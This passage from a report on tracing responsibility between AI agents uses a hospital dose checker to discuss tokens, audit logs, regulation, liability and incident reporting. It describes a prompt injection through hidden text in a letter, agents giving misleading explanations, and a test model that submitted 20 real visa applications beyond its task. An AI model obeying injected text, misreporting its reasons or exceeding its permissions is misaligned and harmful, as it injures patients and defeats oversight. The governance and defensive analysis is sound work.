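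Besanson's defence is to limit each action to what every party in the chain may do. The clerk may view stock, and the ordering agent may view stock and place orders, so the agent may only view stock when acting for the clerk. The tool has to apply this limit instead of checking only the credential of the agent that called it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that combinations of permissions need their own limits. A credential that allows an agent to read documents and send email does not forbid it from emailing those documents to an outsider.

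Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as another form of the confused deputy. Suppose a referral letter contains hidden text telling the ordering agent to order 50 mg, and the agent obeys. The chain of authority from the physician to the agent to the cabinet would look valid, although the physician never wanted that dose. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two maps of each action, one showing who passed authority to whom and one showing where the information came from. The hospital's record of the proposal should list the documents the ordering agent had read. Without that list, an investigator might blame the physician for an instruction that came from the letter.

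### What delegation tokens record

Most proposed technical solutions build on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that shows a service what the program may do. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, 2020) describes how to exchange one token for another when a request passes from system to system.

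The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the cabinet's log would make it look as if the physician had ordered 50 mg in person. Under delegation, the token identifies the physician as the user and has a separate "act" (actor) entry for the system acting. These entries can be nested, so if the ordering agent passes the order to the checking agent, which exchanges the token and sends the order to the cabinet, the final token can list the physician as the user, the checking agent as the current actor and the ordering agent as an earlier one.

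This looks like the audit lineage the hospital needs, but it leaves out a lot:

- The earlier actors are "informational only". A service must base its decision on the current actor and the token's main entries, so the cabinet may not refuse an order because of who handled it earlier.
- The old and new tokens have no lasting connection. If the hospital cancels the physician's token, the one the checking agent has already obtained may keep working.
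- The chain records a delegation without reducing its scope. *Bounded Agents* notes that nothing in the format makes the infrastructure narrow the permission at each handoff.
- *HDP* (2026), which proposes a separate record to travel with each task, observes that the standard has no provision for tying the chain to a specific person's authorisation.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to classify the type of actor, so a reader may not be able to tell whether an approver was a person or a program.

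*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for building and checking the chain, and proposes some. Under these rules, a system joins the chain only when it uses the token to act towards the next system. If the hospital's software asks the checking agent for a verdict and then contacts the cabinet itself, the checking agent never joins the chain, and the token doesn't show that anything approved the order. An optional extension in the draft partly fixes this by letting a system that receives a request sign an acknowledgment that it accepted responsibility for that step, but the signature would not show what the system had examined.

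*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires more fields. Each step in the chain must include who granted the permission, who received it, when, what it covers and which service validated it. It may also include the purpose. A service that relies on the chain must check that the receiver at each step is the granter at the next, and that no step expands the permission. These checks would catch a missing link before the action runs, while the cabinet can still refuse.

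Transaction tokens limit a credential to a single transaction, and changing a detail such as the amount invalidates the token. At the hospital, a token issued for 5 mg could not be used to release 50 mg. These tokens suit a hospital that runs both agents itself better than one that uses an outside screening company. *AIP* (2026) notes that they assume one trust domain and include no proof that the task was completed.

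None of this is settled. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no widely deployed token carries an explicit delegation chain that others can verify cryptographically. According to the same paper, a project on software and AI identity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the lack of a standard format is blocking adoption by companies. Many of the people describing these gaps are also promoting solutions, including the O'Reilly article's author, who works on AIP. But they agree on the basic complaint even though their designs compete, and the text of RFC 8693 supports much of it.

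### Traces, tamper-evident logs and signed mandates

Besides tokens, which record who could act, the hospital can keep traces, which record what ran. OpenTelemetry, a common open-source standard, gives a whole task one identifier. Each operation also has its own identifier and records the identifier of the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI add standard names for details such as the model, the agent and the tool. With these, the hospital could follow the 50 mg order through both agents to the cabinet, provided that every system passes the identifiers along. The conventions make recording the text a model received optional because it may be sensitive, so the hospital would have to choose to keep what the checking agent was shown. A trace also doesn't show whether anyone authorised an operation, only which operation started it.

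When several companies are involved, no single log covers the whole chain. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes that each participant keep its own records and that each request carry shared audit information. An independent third party may also hold a log. These records are meant to connect what the user wanted, who delegated it, what was authorised and what ran.

An injured patient also needs to know that nobody has changed the log since the accident. *Auditable Agents* describes four levels of protection against tampering. At level 0, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, a short code calculated from its contents. If somebody later changes "50 mg" to "5 mg", the code no longer matches and every later link is broken. At level 3, a digital signature lets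 an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

A hospital that controls the whole log and the signing key could rewrite the entries, recalculate the codes and sign the result. To guard against this, it can regularly send the latest code to an outside party, such as its insurer. Signing the log only after an accident gives much weaker protection, because the signature can reveal only changes made after signing. No level of protection can show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

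Payment systems apply signatures to the approval itself. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in 2025, a buyer can sign a digital mandate stating what an agent may buy. In the glove case, the purchasing director might have signed one for 400 boxes at no more than $6,000. The supplier's software could then have rejected the order for 4,000 boxes, which would have avoided the argument about apparent authority. If an AI approver signs instead, the signature proves only that somebody used that system's key on that exact order.

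A click may be even weaker evidence of approval than a signature. Under the IETF's draft on AI agents, a user's confirmation in the agent's own window does not count as authorisation until an authorisation server issues a matching permission. The rule makes sense for records too, because the agent controls both what the user sees in that window and what it reports about the user's answer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

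The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, would not yet apply to the hospital's dose checker.

For most systems, the Act describes what the logs should make possible, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, but does not list the fields they must contain. For remote biometric identification, the log must record the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. This list is a better model for an approval record than the general rule because it includes both the evidence and the people who checked the result.

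Six months may also be too short, because patients often discover an injury late and many legal systems give them years to sue. The hospital should keep approval records for at least as long as a claim is possible.

### Cost and privacy

Recording an approval takes little time. *Auditable Agents* describes a tool that intercepts each action before it runs, checks it against policy and writes a signed, hash-linked entry. Across 1,000 actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. These figures come from the researchers who built the tool. It recorded which system carried out an action, but not the full chain behind it.

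Keeping everything the approver saw takes more storage. Solozobov suggests lightweight, sampled and full records, so that a deployer doesn't have to keep every detail of every decision. Sampling works well for spotting trends, but it can miss the order that later causes an accident, because that order looked routine when it passed the check. The hospital could keep full records for every order that opens the cabinet and lightweight ones for actions that only read data.

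Reconstructing a missing record is much less reliable than keeping one. One method hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part. *Auditable Agents* reports that this method attributed 82–87% of the text correctly in ordinary tests. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution fell to about 21–24%, which was still better than the 0–4% that other methods achieved. Even a perfect version would show which agent wrote "50 mg", but not whether the checking agent had seen the chart.

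Privacy is a more serious objection. A full record of what the checking agent was shown may contain a patient's medical history, and it creates another copy that somebody could steal or misuse. Data protection law also limits how much personal data an organisation may collect and how long it may keep that data. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges this conflict without resolving it.

The hospital can reduce the problem by leaving the chart in the medical records system and storing only a reference to the exact version, along with its hash. An authorised investigator could then confirm what the agent had seen. If the hospital later deletes that version, though, no one can recover it from the hash. The IETF's draft similarly advises services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, because a thief could use a token found in a log. Prasad and colleagues would let a deployer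 choose whether each system sees the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. The cabinet's manufacturer may not need to know which physician began the task, as long as an auditor can find out.

### Whether the stated reason is true

An approver's explanation is the easiest part of the record to read, but it is among the least reliable. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that an agent asked why it acted may give a fluent answer that omits the stored memory, document, tool result or permission that shaped the action. It cites a study in which tampering with a memory shared between agents looked like a fault in the model. An investigator who blamed the model would send the complaint to its developer and leave the corrupted memory in place.

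The record should treat a reason as the approver's own claim and store it beside evidence from other sources. If the checking agent's reason for approving a 50 mg dose is "dose consistent with patient's chart", the hospital can check whether the agent opened the chart. If it didn't, the reason is false, and even if it did, the reason may still be false, since a system can read a file without using it. A better test would be to repeat the approval with a different weight or kidney result in the chart, because a verdict that never changes probably doesn't depend on the chart.

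A false reason still belongs in the record, because someone may have relied on it.

The reasons people give for an override need the same caution. Solozobov concedes that a record of a human override can't show whether the person exercised real judgement. If the pharmacist overrides a refusal and types "clinically appropriate", the entry identifies who accepted the risk. The hospital would learn more by measuring how often that pharmacist overrides correct refusals in a seeded test.

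## Assigning an owner and sending the correction to the right party

The party that pays for an injury often cannot prevent the next one. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the patient could collect the whole loss from the ordering agent's developer. But if the checking agent approved the 50 mg order because it had no dose limit for that drug, the hospital has to add the limit. Indemnities can also leave a developer with a faulty product to fix but nothing to pay. The hospital should therefore decide who fixes what separately from who pays, and it can start before liability is settled.

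### Sorting failures by who can repair them

| What went wrong | How to recognise it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposal | The request was clear, and the proposer repeats the error when an investigator reruns it | The proposer's developer |
| Missed refusal | The approver had the right rule and the facts, and still approved | The approver's developer |
| Missing context or a wrong rule | The approver refuses the same action once it has the right rule and facts | The deployer |
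| Too broad a permission | The action skipped a review it needed, or used access that the task did not require | Whoever granted the permission |
| Unclear request | Competent people read the request in different ways | The user, or whoever designed the request form |

An accident can belong in several rows. Suppose the physician clearly asked for 5 mg, so the request needs no correction. The ordering agent's developer has to find out why 5 became 50. According to the hospital's record, the checking agent had neither the patient's chart nor a limit for this drug, so the hospital has to supply both. The checking agent also reported "dose within safe range" with little basis. Its developer should make it answer "cannot tell" in such cases, because the next hospital may also forget a rule. The manager who let the agents release non-controlled drugs without a pharmacist should reconsider how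 far that permission extends.

An investigator can distinguish the second row from the third by rerunning the approval twice, once with the dose limit added and once with the chart added, to see which missing item mattered.

Sending the correction to the wrong party can waste money and leave the fault in place. In Yang and colleagues' tests of coding agents, stating the missing rules removed most of the misses, while using a stronger model usually did not. A hospital that demanded a better model from the developer might get one and still have no limit for the drug.

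The party that can best repair a fault may not be the one that can act fastest. The hospital could add a fixed rule that afternoon to block any order above 20 mg of the drug. This would protect its own patients, but other hospitals would still be using the faulty ordering agent. The rule could also hide the fault, since staff would stop seeing its effects. The hospital should still send the developer the request, the wrong order and the version number, and keep the complaint open until a new version passes that case and several variations on it, because a version that passes only the original case may contain a patch for that one drug.

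### A named owner for each approver

Somebody has to receive these corrections and follow them up. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, starts from the principle that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. It recommends giving every agent a unique identity, listing it in a central system and tying it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department.

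That leaves a gap, because only one of those three is a person. If the ordering agent's entry points to the checking agent, and the checking agent's entry points to "Pharmacy", an investigator ends up with a department where everyone can say a colleague was responsible. Thompson's idea of prospective design responsibility is stricter because it assigns the duty to particular people. The hospital should follow Thompson and put one person's name beside each approver.

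One of IMDA's case studies comes closer to this. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for the responsible use of the application and for suitable human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, the team that built the application watches for changes in the underlying models, and the people who use a draft check it first. In the hospital, the chief pharmacist might own the checking agent, and the IT department might maintain its connection to the charts.

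The owner's job is to know the latest results of seeded tests, to hear about a new model version before it goes live, and to make sure that each complaint reaches someone who can act on it. The owner does not need to review individual orders, but does need the power to disconnect the approver. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against placing people in a chain just to absorb liability when they lack meaningful control over the outcome. A chief pharmacist who needed a committee's consent to switch off a faulty checker would be in that position.

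### Which actions need a person

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything a user has chosen to reserve, such as purchases above a certain amount. In another of its case studies, the company Dayos sorts IT tickets by severity and by how easily staff can reverse a mistake. For the middle group, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. Dayos keeps the agent away from the most serious tenth of tickets, which includes security changes, an option that is easy to overlook when the only question is who should approve.

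Sending everything to a person would make the check worse. A pharmacist who spent 30 seconds on each of 1,000 orders would need more than eight hours. If the hospital sent only the 50 riskiest, the pharmacist could spend ten minutes on each in the same time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly argues for letting routine actions through and requiring a written justification when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, because people who see too many requests start approving them by habit. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take. Those figures can reveal obvious cases of approval without review, but the circuit-board experiment is a reason not to treat time spent as proof of checking.

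Pharmacists who see only the difficult orders may also get worse at checking ordinary ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could have done, to maintain their skills. The hospital could give pharmacists some ordinary orders for this purpose and include some of its seeded errors to measure how many they catch.

The hospital also has to choose who builds the approver. Two systems from the same developer are more likely to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to use a different developer from the proposer's. But this adds a connection between the two products, which the companies may not have tested. In another IMDA case study, the drug company MSD restricts an agent built into an outside vendor's software to that vendor's own system by default, partly for this reason. Two developers can also blame each other when something fails. For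 dangerous drugs, a second developer is probably still worth it, provided that the hospital tests the connection itself and both contracts require the companies to share records after an accident.

### Liability firebreaks

Some actions should stop the chain until a person gives fresh authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes writing such stops into contracts as "liability firebreaks". An agent that reached a firebreak would have to halt and ask for authority, unless it accepted full liability for everything downstream, in effect insuring the user. The paper calls for stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

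An agent owns nothing, so its promise to accept liability needs someone else's money behind it, and the paper mentions several kinds of backing. A signed spending mandate, such as a $6,000 limit on the glove order, caps what an agent can lose, but it does little for the patient because a cheap tablet can cause a $1 million injury. An agent's operator might also post a bond when bidding for a task, but the paper proposes a small one, meant to discourage junk bids. Insurance is therefore the most realistic backing for a serious injury, if the hospital can find a policy that does not exclude AI.

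Suppose 1 order in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose, the checking agent misses 5% of those, and each miss causes a $1 million loss. Full liability would then cost an average of $5 per order. A company that charges 50 cents per order cannot afford that, so its agent would have to halt every time, and the pharmacists would again have to approve every order.

Suppose the agent halts only on the 2% of orders it is least sure about, and these include four-fifths of the dangerous orders it would otherwise have missed. If the pharmacists catch all of those, the average loss falls to $1 per order. The firebreak is therefore affordable only if the approver is good at recognising the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it is confident when it is mistaken, it will accept liability for orders it should have referred.

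If the firebreak is at the checking agent, it covers what the cabinet does after the approval. Moving it to the ordering agent also covers the checking agent's mistake, so the ordering agent's developer would be paying for errors by a product that the hospital chose. A developer in that position should ask for the right to inspect the checking agent and demand repairs. Otherwise the contract settles who pays the hospital but leaves the fault uncorrected.

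### When the agents belong to different organisations

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, is organised around the point at which one organisation's control ends. It sorts deployments into tiers by how much common governance the agents have. Applied to the hospital, the tiers look like this:

| Common governance | Hospital example | Who can get a fault repaired |
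|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all the agents | The hospital configures and runs both agents | The hospital, except for faults inside the developers' models |
| Several organisations follow agreed rules | An outside screening company runs the checking agent | Each company for its own agent, and the others through the agreed rules |
| No central authority | The ordering agent finds a checker on the open internet | The hospital for its own agent, and perhaps nobody for the checker |

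Singapore's framework is more useful for the first two rows. IMDA divides the work inside an organisation among its leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. For outside suppliers, it recommends settling duties by contract and asking for disclosures, a separate identity for each agent and logs of what the agents did. If a supplier cannot provide these, the deployer should consider using another product or giving the agent a narrower task.

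In the last row, there may be no contract to put those duties in. The Australian paper acknowledges this more openly. It identifies who can act on each risk, and where no existing party can, it describes the gap for policymakers without recommending a particular law. The sensible response for a hospital is to avoid the situation in that row and forbid the ordering agent to choose its own checker. An online shop cannot avoid it as easily if it wants its agents to deal with strangers' agents.

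### Duties to report an incident

A repair at one hospital does not help others that use the same product unless somebody tells them or the developer. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission's draft guidance (2025) repeats the Act's definition, which covers incidents that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. An approver that let through another system's harmful action would seem to have led to the incident indirectly. The developers of both systems might then have to report the same event, and each would have a reason to emphasize the other's part in it. A deployer can help the authorities by giving both companies the same record.

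These duties are not yet in force. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that this is because the final amendments kept the Commission's proposed delay to the high-risk rules. Even when the rules take effect, the Act's reporting duty will mostly not cover the hospital's dose checker. For medical devices, the duty is limited to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires manufacturers to report serious injuries. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under a separate duty.

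The United States has moved faster but less formally. In September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration's AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. A month later, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

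The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded on 9 October with a statement that Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. It warned that the government would not tolerate "delayed notification" and called the process "not optional". But it named no penalty and did not explain how the government would enforce these requirements.

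The dates in that case show the limits of such a warning. The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, and it told the department on 8 October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incidents, and only better monitoring can shorten that part. The failure looks like too broad a permission, since a test that needed only a practice form could reach the real one. If so, whoever set up the test would be responsible for fixing it.

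Hoefer writes that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, and that three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. In December the Justice Department issued guidance on companies' use of AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance cites the White House accord, under which companies are expected to detect problems quickly and fix them.

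The October statement is addressed to AI companies, but a deployer such as the hospital will often be the first to know about an injury. The hospital's contracts should therefore require it to notify both developers promptly, and require each developer to warn its other customers if the fault could affect them.

### Whether blame discourages reporting

People who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet about mistakes, and for half a century aviation has tried to remove that reason. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

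The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots and removes their names from the reports. The FAA generally does not fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

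In 2001, Denmark passed a law that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported their own errors. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. This is strong evidence that controllers had been leaving many errors unreported. It is weaker evidence that protection from punishment alone caused the increase, because the same law made reporting compulsory and allowed penalties for staying silent. The increase also doesn't show that flying became safer.

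The American government appears to be moving towards a similar mixture for AI. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, says that in mid-November the task force advised agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials reportedly thought the old standards for taking action discouraged reporting. Newsroom America lists a think tank's update on the task force's recommendations about liability for cyberattacks. That listing supports the outline of this account but not its details.

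The comparison with aviation is imperfect because a pilot who reports a mistake mainly worries about losing a licence, while a company may worry about lawsuits, customers and its share price. Leniency from regulators does not remove those worries. The Danish example suggests keeping the duty to report alongside any protection. It also makes sense to give more protection to the employee who raises the problem than to the company that sold the product.

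The hospital can adopt the aviation rule for near misses. If a pharmacist approves a 50 mg order and a nurse stops it at the bedside, the pharmacist should be able to report the error without facing discipline, unless it was deliberate or reckless. If the patient receives the drug and is injured, the hospital should investigate fully and tell the patient, who keeps the right to claim compensation.

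Approval steps also produce near-miss reports without anyone having to admit a mistake. Each time the checking agent correctly refuses an order, the hospital records an error by the ordering agent, and each time a pharmacist stops an order that the checking agent passed, it records an error at the approval step. The hospital could send the first group of reports to the ordering agent's developer every week. The checking agent's owner could sort the second group by cause and send that agent's developer only the cases in which the agent had the right rule and the facts it needed.
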